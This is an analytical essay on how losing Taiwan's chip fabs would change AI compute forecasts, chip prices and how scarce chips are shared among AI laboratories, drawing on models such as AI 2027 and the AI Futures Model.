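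The forecast adds 60 million H100-equivalents produced in 2027 to a stock of 40 million. If a closure at the start of that year cut production to a tenth of that, or 6 million, the stock would end the year at 46 million instead of 100 million. In the forecast, each of the two or three leading companies has 15 to 20 percent of the world's compute by then. At those shares, each would have about 7 to 9 million H100-equivalents instead of 15 to 20 million.

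Changing only the production figures would leave several errors in the forecast. It projects the cost of owning an H100-equivalent separately, so that cost would still fall from $20,000 in 2026 to $15,000 in 2027. But if buyers spent the projected trillion dollars on 6 million H100-equivalents, each would cost about $167,000. Dean also projected the companies' shares separately, based on expected revenue and investment in a growing market. Those shares would need new estimates for a market in which buyers compete for a tenth of the chips.

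The single growth rate for production would fail too. Dean followed mainly TSMC and SK Hynix and expected the rest of the market to show similar trends. After a closure, TSMC's output would collapse while its competitors expanded as fast as they could, and Korean HBM plants would have spare capacity. The modeller would have to project logic, packaging and memory separately and take the smallest as the limit on chip output. Europe 2031's forecast draws heavily on Dean's, so it would probably need the same changes.

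The baseline also needs updating, because the stock has grown faster than 2.25-fold a year. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Epoch AI's November figure for the latest year was 2.6-fold. A closure leaves the stock further below trend when the trend is faster. If a closure removes nine-tenths of a year's additions, the stock ends the year at 50 percent of trend with 2.25-fold growth, 45 percent with 2.6-fold growth, and 37 percent with 3.3-fold growth.

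### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, released a new model of when AI will automate AI research. One of the model's main milestones is the automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The model extrapolates METR's time horizons but adjusts the trend's speed for the compute, human labour and AI labour that go into research.

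*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* takes as input a series of yearly compute values for the leading AI company, which the forecasters estimate outside the model. They gave limits on chip production as one reason why growth might slow. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project explained that the series grows more slowly in later years. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the group's previous model did. Slower growth in compute and human labour accounts for roughly one of those years, and counting the compute used for experiments accounts for another.

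To study a closure, a modeller would replace the compute series with a lower one. This avoids the false choice between prices and quantities, but leaves the modeller with the difficult work of estimating how many chips the surviving factories make and how many of them the leading company gets. The model cannot show how buyers react to the shortage, because spending and prices do not affect the series.

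The effect on dates could differ greatly from what Whitfill and colleagues' rule would give for the same series. Their rule slows progress in proportion to the slowdown in compute growth, but in most of the AI Futures Model's simulations, most progress towards human-level AI comes from software. In 38 percent of the simulations, once AI has fully automated the research, its improving judgement about which experiments to run would be enough to make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last, even with no additional compute. A closure after that point would slow AI progress in those simulations but not stop the acceleration.

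The model omits the use of AI to design chips or build factories. The forecasters correct for this by hand, usually by shortening the time between automated coding and more advanced AI. For example, Brendan Halstead capped that stage at ten, five or two years in many of his simulations. These caps are harder to defend if the most advanced fabs have closed, since AI would first have to help replace them.

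#### The updates of 2026

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons, which did not include chip supply, were new time-horizon data, a faster estimated trend and, for Kokotajlo, a lower requirement for the milestone.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an August change to the forecasting model that would help it represent a supply loss. The earlier version did not account for the time a company needs to train an AI model with its latest algorithms. The new version simulates the leading company's training run, so a cut in compute also delays the use of software improvements. The forecasters wanted to study policies that reduce the compute available for AI development, but a modeller could also use this feature to study the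 loss of compute in a war. The compute series had not changed since December, although Halstead had come to expect more investment than it implied.

The group's closest published estimate of the effect of a supply loss is for a deliberate restriction. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving compute away from research that makes AI more capable. They roughly estimate that capping such research at 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid self-reinforcing improvement in AI, by a year. In their example company, this research uses 64 percent of compute, so the cap would immediately cut it by about three-quarters.

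A closure would take longer to have an effect of that size. If the stock was due to grow 2.6-fold a year and the surviving factories kept adding a tenth of the first year's planned amount, the stock would take two years to fall to 20 percent of trend, so the one-year delay is only a rough guide. A company short of chips could also move compute from customers to research, the reverse of what Larsen and Dean propose.

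### A simulated invasion

One forecast that does include a war is *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a 2025 LessWrong post that adds an invasion to the AI 2027 scenario. In one of that scenario's two endings, the leading American company slows down to make its AI safe before going further. The post is about whether the company would still be far enough ahead of China to do so. It considers invasions in March and November 2026, and both months have now passed without one.

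The code tracks the compute of two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. OpenBrain starts in May 2025 with about nine times DeepCent's compute, but DeepCent's compute grows fivefold a year while OpenBrain's grows 3.4-fold. The code stores each company's stock of compute and its monthly additions as separate variables, so the invasion can cut OpenBrain's additions by a factor of 18 without reducing its existing stock. GATE's equation cannot do this directly. At the same time, the American government gives OpenBrain its rivals' compute, which multiplies both its stock and its remaining additions by 2.5. DeepCent gets a similar merger in May 2026 and steals OpenBrain's model in January 2027.

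In one of the author's two versions, the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of compute, so a company with a quarter of the compute moves half as fast. OpenBrain is eight months ahead of DeepCent after a November 2026 invasion and the theft, but only three months ahead after a March invasion, which the author considers too little for a safe slowdown. Without the theft, OpenBrain keeps its lead.

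In the other version, progress is proportional to compute itself. DeepCent then catches up with OpenBrain 41 months after May 2025 if the invasion happens in November 2026, and after 37 months if it happens in March. If the invasion happens in November and OpenBrain doesn't receive its rivals' compute, DeepCent catches up after 33 months.

The results also depend heavily on whether the government can quickly merge the companies' data centres. Under the code's rules for a November invasion, OpenBrain has 37 percent of its trend compute after 41 months with the merger and 15 percent without it. The square-root rule converts those levels to 61 and 38 percent of the trend speed.

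The largest weakness is the treatment of China. The post says the invasion would force both countries to rely on domestic chips, but the code cuts only OpenBrain's supply. DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and after 41 months it is over 600 times its starting level and almost three times OpenBrain's. The finding that China catches up depends heavily on this assumption.

OpenBrain's additions are also unrealistic after the initial cut, because they return to growing 3.4-fold a year. The loss then has the same effect as multiplying prices by a constant while spending stays on trend, and the surviving fabs expand as fast as the whole industry did before the loss. The square-root rule has little support either. The author took it from a remark in AI 2027 that about half of past progress came from better algorithms and half from more compute, which doesn't imply a square root.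 The simulation is still a useful template, since a modeller could correct the growth of additions and DeepCent's supply by changing a few lines.

### Whether a forecast should include a war

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says that AI forecasters either rarely consider a war over Taiwan or assume that AI would cause it. In AI 2027, for example, China contemplates invading or blockading Taiwan only in response to America's lead in compute. The post argues that a war could easily start for other reasons before either government takes advanced AI seriously. It cites a prediction market that put the chance of an invasion at about 22 percent by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030, though the author thought the first figure a little high. Neither figure includes a blockade, which could also stop chip exports.

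The author accepts that forecasters may reasonably leave outside shocks out of a model, but asks them to say so clearly and, if the chance of a shock is significant, to estimate it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* partly does this. It extends existing trends to 2030 and names a chip shortage among the most credible reasons they might break.

There is a good argument for keeping a war out of the baseline. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, without a war, an AI milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in the ten years from the start of 2028, so the median is the start of 2033. The forecaster also sees a 22 percent chance of a war before 2028 that would delay the milestone by three years. Including the war moves the overall median by only about eight months, to a date that describes neither future well, because the median is 2033 without a war and 2036 with one. Two separate forecasts and a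 probability would tell the reader more, and anyone who disagreed about the chance of war could substitute another number.

The AI Futures Project gave a similar reason in August 2026, when it decided to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the forecasters had not been clear about this before, and that they considered such a forecast more informative than one that tried to allow for every possible slowdown, such as government intervention. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

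Neither condition makes clear how the forecasts treat a war over Taiwan. A war would not be a deliberate slowdown of AI, but losing the fabs would change what is technically feasible. No 2026 forecast seems to both give a probability for a Taiwan conflict and estimate how the loss of chips would change its dates.

The shorter forecasts do weaken the complaint. When the post appeared, some of the AI Futures forecasters expected superintelligence in the 2030s, which left many years in which a war could come first. Its author advises readers who are confident of much earlier dates to give the argument less weight. If the November forecast is right, a war would have to start within about a year to come before the milestone. During the first months of that war, developers would still have nearly all the chips they had expected.

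## How scarce chips are shared out among buyers

The AI Futures Model and the AI 2027 forecast both depend on how many chips the leading company gets. Sellers often charge less than the price at which demand would match supply. Buyers then want more chips than there are, and contracts, sellers' decisions or government orders determine who gets them, whereas at the higher price the companies' budgets would. This rationing can leave a rich laboratory with money it cannot spend on chips, and give a poorer one more chips than it could have bought at auction.

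### A shortage without a price spike

Chipmakers were already rationing in 2026, with all of Taiwan's fabs running. After TSMC's annual general meeting in June, its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Yet in a BBC News interview, the finance chief, Wendell Huang, ruled out sudden "fourfold, fivefold" price rises, though he left room for smaller ones (*World's largest chipmaker does not rule out price rises as costs increase*, 2026). PC Gamer's *The BBC quizzed chip maker TSMC on the possibility of increased prices* points out that nobody asked Huang about a doubling or tripling. Wei told shareholders he would "like" to raise prices.

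Wei explained the policy to analysts in July, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He didn't want to squeeze customers out of the market, he doubted they could survive such an increase, and he counted their trust among TSMC's main advantages. He said it takes about five years to choose a manufacturer's technology, prepare a chip for it and reach volume production. A customer that felt exploited could spend those years moving its next design to Samsung or Intel.

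TSMC's accounts fit this policy. Its gross margin was 66.2 percent in the first quarter of 2026, 67.7 percent in the second and 66.4 percent in the third. If TSMC had doubled its prices after the first quarter and its costs had stayed the same, its margin would have reached about 83 percent. New factories held the margin down by a few points, so prices may have risen a little. S&P Global (2026) found that analysts expected TSMC's growth to come mainly from selling more wafers and using its plants more fully. Memory makers behaved differently. Wei said he was jealous of one memory company's 86 percent margin, which means that it was selling chips for about seven times what they cost to make, compared with about three times for TSMC.

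Wei's worry about customers' survival makes more sense for phone makers than for Nvidia. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays suppliers $10,000 for a chip that it sells for $40,000. If logic dies account for 13 to 14 percent of that cost, a fivefold rise in wafer prices would add about $5,400, or 14 percent of the selling price. Even if Nvidia passed on the full increase, demand for AI chips would fall by only 12 percent at ε = 1. An analyst on the July call assumed that demand for the most advanced wafers was 30 to 50 percent above supply. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". The price increase that TSMC ruled out would therefore have driven out phone makers long before it reduced AI demand to match supply.

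Nobody knows whether this restraint would continue after a fab closure. A company with few wafers left to sell has less reason to keep its customers loyal, and packaging companies outside Taiwan have made no such promise. TSMC may be changing its approach even without a closure. Supply chain sources in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describe the October earnings call as an increasingly open assertion of bargaining power.

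If prices stay low, a modeller should calculate spending from the number of chips, since buyers can spend only the old price times the quantity available. They leave the rest of their budgets unspent or use it for something else, such as renting older chips.

### Contracts and prepayments

Many buyers reserve supply years ahead and sometimes help pay for the capacity. By November 2026, Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion, more than four and a half times its quarterly revenue, according to Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia also announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to support extra production of substrates, the small boards on which chips are mounted.

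After a closure, the value of a contract would depend on where the supplier's plants are. Nvidia might lose much of what it had reserved from Kinsus, which is Taiwanese, but keep what it had reserved from Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which is Korean. A laboratory's contract with a cloud company for chips that TSMC has yet to package in Taiwan could also be worth very little.

Under section 2-615 of the US Uniform Commercial Code, a seller that loses part of its capacity to an event neither side had planned for must divide its remaining output among customers in a "fair and reasonable" way. The seller may include regular customers who have no current contract. Many contracts set their own terms, though, and a court might not accept that a war over Taiwan was unexpected after so many years of warnings.

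Contracts also distort the price other buyers pay. Suppose buyers wanted 100 chips at the old price and only 10 are available. Buyers who wanted 50 of the 100 have contracts for 8 of the 10 at the old price, and the others compete for the remaining 2. At ε = 1, the open-market price rises 25-fold, but the average price paid is only 5.8 times the old price. If all 10 chips had been auctioned, the price would have risen tenfold.

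Buyers who signed early with a plant that survives do best. A modeller can represent this by giving them their contracted chips at the contract price, removing both from the market, and applying the demand formula to the remaining chips and buyers.

### How TSMC and Nvidia choose

A seller that keeps its price low has to choose among its customers. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in April, Wei said TSMC does not "play favorites". In July, he said the company was working with customers to allocate wafers in a way that kept the supply of ordinary processors, graphics chips and other AI chips in balance.

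Most of the extra output still went to high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips and server processors. TSMC's revenue grew by $10.8 billion between the first and third quarters, and about nine-tenths of that came from this category, based on the shares in the April call and in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). Revenue from phone chips rose only from about $9.3 billion to $9.8 billion. Expensive memory was also reducing phone sales, so the difference need not mean that TSMC favoured high-performance computing customers.

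Rationing gives customers a reason to exaggerate. A company that expects to receive half of what it orders can order twice as much as it needs. Wei told analysts that he believed what each customer said about its demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore checks the progress of data centres, including their buildings and racks, to make sure its chips won't sit in storage. The Korean news site iNews24 reported that by October TSMC had sent teams to inspect power supplies and construction in the United States. After these checks, TSMC still estimated that demand exceeded supply.

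Nvidia has described a similar policy. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told analysts in February 2024 that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and saw no point in sending them to a data centre that wasn't ready. Money alone did not get a buyer to the front of the queue. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, told investors later that year that he and Elon Musk had begged Huang for more chips over dinner. A company could also pass its place in the queue to another with the same owner. CNBC reported in June 2024 that Musk had told Nvidia to send his social network, X, 12,000 H100s reserved for Tesla.

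These policies favour established customers with finished buildings and enough electricity. After a closure, nearly every large buyer would have data centres waiting for chips, so sellers could no longer use readiness to choose among them. Sellers would probably allocate chips by past deliveries instead, which customers cannot inflate afterwards. A modeller should then base each laboratory's share on its purchases before the closure, and should not treat the order book as a measure of demand.

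### Government priority orders

A government can also put its own orders first. The main American law that allows this is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress renews periodically. The Act's Defense Priorities and Allocations System gives orders a DO rating or the higher DX rating. A company has to schedule DX orders ahead of DO orders, and DO orders ahead of unrated ones. It cannot charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. It also has to put the same rating on its orders for the parts it needs, which passes the priority down the supply chain. The Act protects the company from liability if obeying makes it break another contract.

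Ratings are for national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include energy and critical infrastructure. A commercial laboratory would benefit only if the government decided that its work qualified. The Act also lets the president control the general distribution of a material, but only after finding that it is scarce, that defence depends on it, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI chips might well meet those conditions after a fab closure.

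The Act applies to companies under American jurisdiction. The US government could tell Nvidia which customers to supply first, wherever the chips were made, and could give orders to TSMC's Arizona fabs. It could not use the Act to make a Korean plant serve Nvidia ahead of the plant's other customers. Other governments have their own emergency powers, and a country with a working packaging line might use its powers to serve domestic buyers.

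When a government issues priority orders, chips go to the organisations it favours, regardless of their budgets. A modeller should subtract these orders from the quantity cap before sharing out the rest. Priority chips that go into military systems or intelligence work add nothing to a laboratory's training compute, so the forecast should leave them out.

### Export controls

Export controls determine which buyers may buy chips. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since then. In 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill with a provision, the GAIN AI Act, that would have made chip sellers serve American buyers before exporting to China and certain other countries. Congress left the provision out of the final law.

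Excluding some buyers through export controls leaves more chips for the rest, but only slightly more in a severe shortage. If a tenth of normal supply survives and the excluded buyers used to take a tenth of all chips, the others receive 11 percent of their normal supply instead of 10 percent. The controls affect the excluded buyers far more. If the only working packaging lines are in countries that keep their output at home, a laboratory elsewhere gets no new chips.

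A single world total is therefore too simple when trade is restricted. The modeller needs a separate cap for each group of countries that still trade with one another, and should calculate a laboratory's share from its own group's total. Smuggling still moves some chips between groups. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls.

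### Resale and rental

Whoever receives a chip below the clearing price can profit by selling it or renting it out. Rents can therefore rise to the clearing level even if the price of a new chip does not. This seems to have been happening in 2026, when the hourly rent of Nvidia's B200 nearly doubled between June and late November while TSMC's margin hardly changed.

If buyers could freely resell or rent out chips, the chips would end up with the highest bidders no matter who received them first, and the original allocation would mainly determine who profited. In practice, long leases keep chips with their current users, and sellers can give customers who resell a smaller allocation next time. A laboratory that believes it is close to a major advance may also be unwilling to rent computers to a rival at any price, and a government that gave a laboratory priority would probably forbid it to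 resell.

A modeller can start from the rationed allocation and estimate what share of the chips is likely to be traded. The traded chips go to buyers according to their budgets, at the clearing price. The rest stay with the buyers chosen by the seller or government.

### The memory shortage of 2026

In the memory market, sellers do let prices rise. The market research firm IDC (2025) called the competition between HBM and ordinary memory for factory space a zero-sum game. It expected DRAM supply to grow 16 percent in 2026, less than in a normal year, even though demand was growing much faster.

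AI buyers have secured scarce memory chips ahead of other buyers. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available capacity for DRAM and for flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. This estimate comes from an IDC forecast published in December and described in Gangwar (2026), *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. The table gives the rest of the forecast.

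| Yearly change | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Average phone price | +28.7% | +16.5% |
| Phone shipments | −14% | −12.6% |
| PC shipments | −13.9% | −11.2% |

Phone shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 22 percent lower than a year earlier, a record drop, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). IDC expects little relief before the second half of 2028 because manufacturers are likely to offer new memory capacity to AI and server customers first.

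By 2027 the average phone would cost $682, about 50 percent more than in 2025, partly because there would be fewer cheap phones. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall by 353 million, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Total shipments fall by only about 314 million, so shipments of phones at $200 or more rise slightly, though some of them will be former budget models whose prices have gone up.

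Competition for chips among phone makers may be a better guide to the effects of a fab closure than competition between phones and AI, because phone makers are rivals in the same business. IDC expects shipments to fall 2.8 percent for Apple and 15.8 percent for Android phones in 2027. Gartner (2026), another research firm, says premium phones suffer less because their margins are higher, and expected buyers of basic phones to leave the market five times as fast as premium buyers. Contracts also helped Apple and Samsung, which had agreements securing components up to 24 months ahead, according to *AI's Hunger For Memory Chips Could Shrink Smartphone and PC Sales*, a summary of IDC's earlier analysis. Companies with thinner margins, such as Xiaomi, were more exposed. Prices and contracts thus favoured the same companies, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

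### Helium and the limits of the comparison

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 set off similar competition for helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers and as an inert gas. The Persian Gulf supplies about a third of the world's helium, mostly from Qatar. Epoch AI cites an estimate that semiconductors account for 24 percent of helium use. If chipmakers had kept buying as much as before while a third of the supply was missing, all other users, including hospitals with MRI scanners, would have had about 44 percent less.

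Experts interviewed by the New York Times expected chipmakers to outbid other users for helium, though moving the gas might be difficult. Epoch AI found this plausible because AI chips and HBM are so profitable, but had little confidence in its knowledge of helium. TSMC said in April that it had safety stocks and suppliers in several regions, and its revenue rose 12 percent in the second quarter. That is consistent with the experts' forecast, but TSMC may not have had to outbid anyone.

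In both markets, AI companies and their suppliers could take a scarce input from customers who earned less from it. Helium is also such a small part of a chip's cost that a manufacturer can pay several times the usual price with little effect on its profits. These cases support the earlier assumption that AI companies would outbid phone makers for surviving logic wafers.

The memory and helium shortages are much weaker evidence about a shortage of AI chips. AI already uses most of the world's advanced packaging, so AI buyers could displace few other customers. The bidders would be AI laboratories and cloud companies, all with access to large amounts of money, and one could get more chips only if another got fewer. Memory supply was still growing in 2026, and two-thirds of the helium remained, whereas a fab closure might leave a tenth of normal AI chip production. Governments had little reason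 to decide which phone maker got memory, but they would have strong reasons to intervene over AI chips.

### Three laboratories and a tenth of the chips

The channels can be combined in one formula for the number of new chips a laboratory receives:

laboratory's chips = its priority orders + its contracted chips + its share × (cap − all priority orders − all contracted chips)

In an invented example, three laboratories together normally buy a million chips a year at $40,000 each. Laboratory A buys 500,000, B buys 300,000 and C buys 200,000. A fab closure then leaves them 100,000 chips. No supply contracts survive, and ε is 1, so each laboratory would spend a fixed budget at auction whatever the price. A has rich investors and doubles its budget from $20 billion to $40 billion, while B still has $12 billion and C still has $8 billion.

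At auction, the three buyers spend $60 billion on 100,000 chips, so the price rises to $600,000 each, and A receives two-thirds of the chips. If the seller keeps the old price and shares the chips in proportion to past orders, A receives half. In the last two cases, the government places a priority order for 60,000 chips on behalf of one laboratory, and the seller divides the other 40,000 in proportion to past orders.

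| Method | A's chips | B's chips | C's chips | A's share | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 66,700 | 20,000 | 13,300 | 67% | $600,000 |
| Past orders | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50% | $40,000 |
| Government priority for C | 20,000 | 12,000 | 68,000 | 20% | $40,000 |
| Government priority for A | 80,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 80% | $40,000 |

The auction favours A only because A raised more money. If budgets had not changed, the auction would also have given A half the chips, at $400,000 each. When the seller allocates chips by past orders, A spends $2 billion and has $38 billion left. If the laboratories could then trade at the auction price, A would buy about 16,700 chips from B and C for $10 billion. All three would end up with the same number of chips as in the auction, but most of the $10 billion would be profit for B and C.

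These large differences in new chips have a smaller effect on the total compute each laboratory can use. Suppose a normal year's million chips would have raised the laboratories' installed stock 2.6-fold, the recent annual rate for the world. The laboratories would then have had 625,000 chips when the fabs closed, and A, with half, would have had 312,500. After a year, A has between 332,500 and 392,500 chips, depending on the allocation method, or 41 to 48 percent of the 812,500 it would have had on trend. A's best outcome is only 18 percent above its worst. If 100,000 chips keep arriving each year and the allocation method stays the same, the gap grows to 48 percent after three years.

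## What money can still buy for a frontier training run

The three laboratories in the last example could buy only a tenth of their usual number of chips, but each still had more compute after a year than on the day the fabs closed. Even under a cap, one laboratory can grow faster than the world's installed stock by taking a larger share of it. A laboratory that starts with a fifth of the stock can grow at most fivefold this way, and after that it can grow only as fast as the stock does.

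Suppose the installed stock is 1 when the fabs close, the laboratory holds 0.2, and the surviving fabs add 0.1 over the next year. If the laboratory buys every new chip, it ends the year with 0.3, or 1.5 times what it started with. If it also absorbs two rivals that each hold 0.2, it ends with 0.7, or 3.5 times what it started with. It can't repeat a gain of that size, because all other users together then hold only 0.4.

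Both gains are smaller than a normal year's growth in frontier training runs, those about as large as the largest of their time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these runs grow four- to fivefold a year, though data on closed models are limited after early 2025. At 4.5-fold a year, a 1.5-fold gain takes about three months and a 3.5-fold gain about ten. If the laboratory tried to keep its total compute growing fourfold a year by enlarging its share of the world's AI chips, it would own all of them after about fifteen months.

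If the stock had been growing at the recent 2.6-fold a year, a tenth of the planned additions would be 0.16 rather than 0.1. Buying that whole tenth would take the laboratory to 0.36, a 1.8-fold gain, still less than five months of normal growth.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of them were running, assuming installation takes three months. The table shows how much compute five leading laboratories used at that date and each laboratory's share of the 16 million. The compute figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

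| Laboratory | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 38 percent of the world's AI compute. The rest served smaller developers, users of open models, the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social networks, and AI for fields such as biology. If installation takes six months, only 12 million chips were running, and every share in the table is a third higher.

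Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google alone owns about 25 percent of all the compute sold since 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use from cloud companies.

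The 2026 International AI Safety Report repeats a 2024 study's range of 10 to 40 percent for one company's share of the world's compute. In the newer figures, the share Google owns is in the middle of that range and the share OpenAI uses is close to the bottom. A modeller who gives a laboratory 40 percent today would be assuming a far larger share than any laboratory used at the end of 2025.

Those shares have probably risen since. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, whereas the world's stock tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two leading developers start with 20 percent of the stock between them and quadruple their compute each year while the stock triples. Their combined share reaches 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. If shares keep rising, a later fab closure would leave a leading laboratory less time to grow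 by acquiring existing chips. With the supply assumed in the earlier example, a laboratory with 11 percent of the stock could keep growing fourfold a year for nearly 21 months, but one with 40 percent would need the entire stock in less than nine.

### Buying new chips

Even a very rich laboratory is unlikely to buy the whole year's supply of new chips. In an auction among buyers with fixed budgets, its share of the chips equals its share of total spending.

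One rich buyer, Anthropic, had $131 billion on hand when it published the prospectus for its share sale, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the laboratory in the example spent that much on new chips in one year and everyone else spent $500 billion, it would get 21 percent of them, which would raise its own compute from 0.2 to about 0.22. It would have to spend $4.5 trillion to get nine-tenths of the new chips.

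Much of this money is also committed. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic would no longer owe some of those payments if suppliers could not deliver, but it would still owe rent on the chips it was already using.

### Renting from owners and rivals

Most of the compute that a rich laboratory could add is already installed in someone else's data centre, and even a competitor may rent it out. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents built by its rival xAI (now SpaceXAI), and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equalled a quarter of the compute Anthropic had been using at the end of 2025, and about half of SpaceXAI's. Epoch AI reports a price of up to $15 billion a year and thinks it may include a large premium. By October, Anthropic's deals with SpaceX were worth up to $120.5 billion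 through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

Developers that rent chips depend on owners who have their own uses for them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, invest in it and compete with it, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Scarcity makes that more likely, and an owner can decline to renew a lease when it ends.

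Google has the most room to do this. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and that its DeepMind laboratory used about 1.6 million of them. If Google gave DeepMind everything, the laboratory's compute would grow 2.5-fold without Google buying any more chips. Owning chips could therefore matter more after a fab closure than having money to buy them. But Google would lose its income from renting out AI chips, the systems that support its advertising would stop, and laboratories that rent from Google, including Anthropic, would lose compute.

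Anthropic is trying to depend less on these suppliers by leasing data centres and filling them with chips it orders itself. Forlini reports rent of $125.2 billion over five years. The plan would help after a closure only to the extent that the chips had already arrived.

### Merging with rivals

If OpenAI had taken over the other four laboratories in the table, it would have had 3.5 times its own compute at the end of 2025, the same gain as in the example. But three of those four belong to Google, Meta and SpaceX, which can hardly be forced to sell. Merging with Anthropic alone would have given OpenAI 1.7 times its own compute.

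Competition authorities might block a merger, and cloud companies might refuse to transfer their leases to the merged company. A government could remove the legal obstacles, as the American government does in the LessWrong simulation of an invasion. The merged company would have to serve both sets of users, but it would need only one leading model and would not have to run the same experiment twice, so its largest training run could grow by a larger proportion than its total compute.

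### Moving chips from users to training

A laboratory can also enlarge its final training run without more chips by moving compute from serving users or from other research. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to serve users and half for research and development, according to Epoch AI's explorer. At Anthropic, training and research cost $4.1 billion that year, about 60% of the total, and serving users cost about $2.7 billion, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other preparatory work rather than the final run, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other laboratories.

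A laboratory loses least by training on chips that its users leave idle. A source told Axios (*AI's compute wars*, 2026) that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money. Anthropic has also reduced users' quotas at peak times. Once a laboratory uses its off-peak hours for training, any further compute has to come from experiments or paying customers.

Some of the chips that serve users may also be unavailable for training. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the laboratories' models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may be unable to move this compute to research. Judging from its figures, these chips made up about a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

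A laboratory that moves chips from serving customers to training loses the revenue they earned until the new model is ready. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.5 billion, or about $1.67 for each dollar of compute spent on users. Running 500,000 H100s for 120 days costs about $2.9 billion at $2 an hour per chip, and about $29 billion if rents rise tenfold. A laboratory that owns its chips bears the same cost in rent it could have collected.

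Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 show some of this pressure. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute rose from 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter to 58 percent in the third. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) reports that $5 billion of the third quarter's costs went on short-term compute, which the company said was significantly more expensive than compute under multi-year contracts. An operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million, although a $2 billion charge for matching donations would have been enough to cause that by itself. Quarterly revenue grew by $5.4 billion and compute costs by about $4.3 billion, or $1.26 of new revenue for each new dollar of compute, compared with average revenue of just over $2 per dollar of compute in the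 second quarter.

### Why a laboratory might train less

High rents make training more expensive, but they also make a better model more valuable, because the laboratory earns more from each scarce chip that serves users. In a hypothetical example, a run occupies a tenth of a laboratory's chips for a year, so it costs a tenth of what all the chips could have earned. The new model then raises earnings by 20 percent for one year on the half of the chips that serve users. If the laboratory has no more chips than before, the gain is also a tenth of a year's potential earnings, and the run only breaks even.

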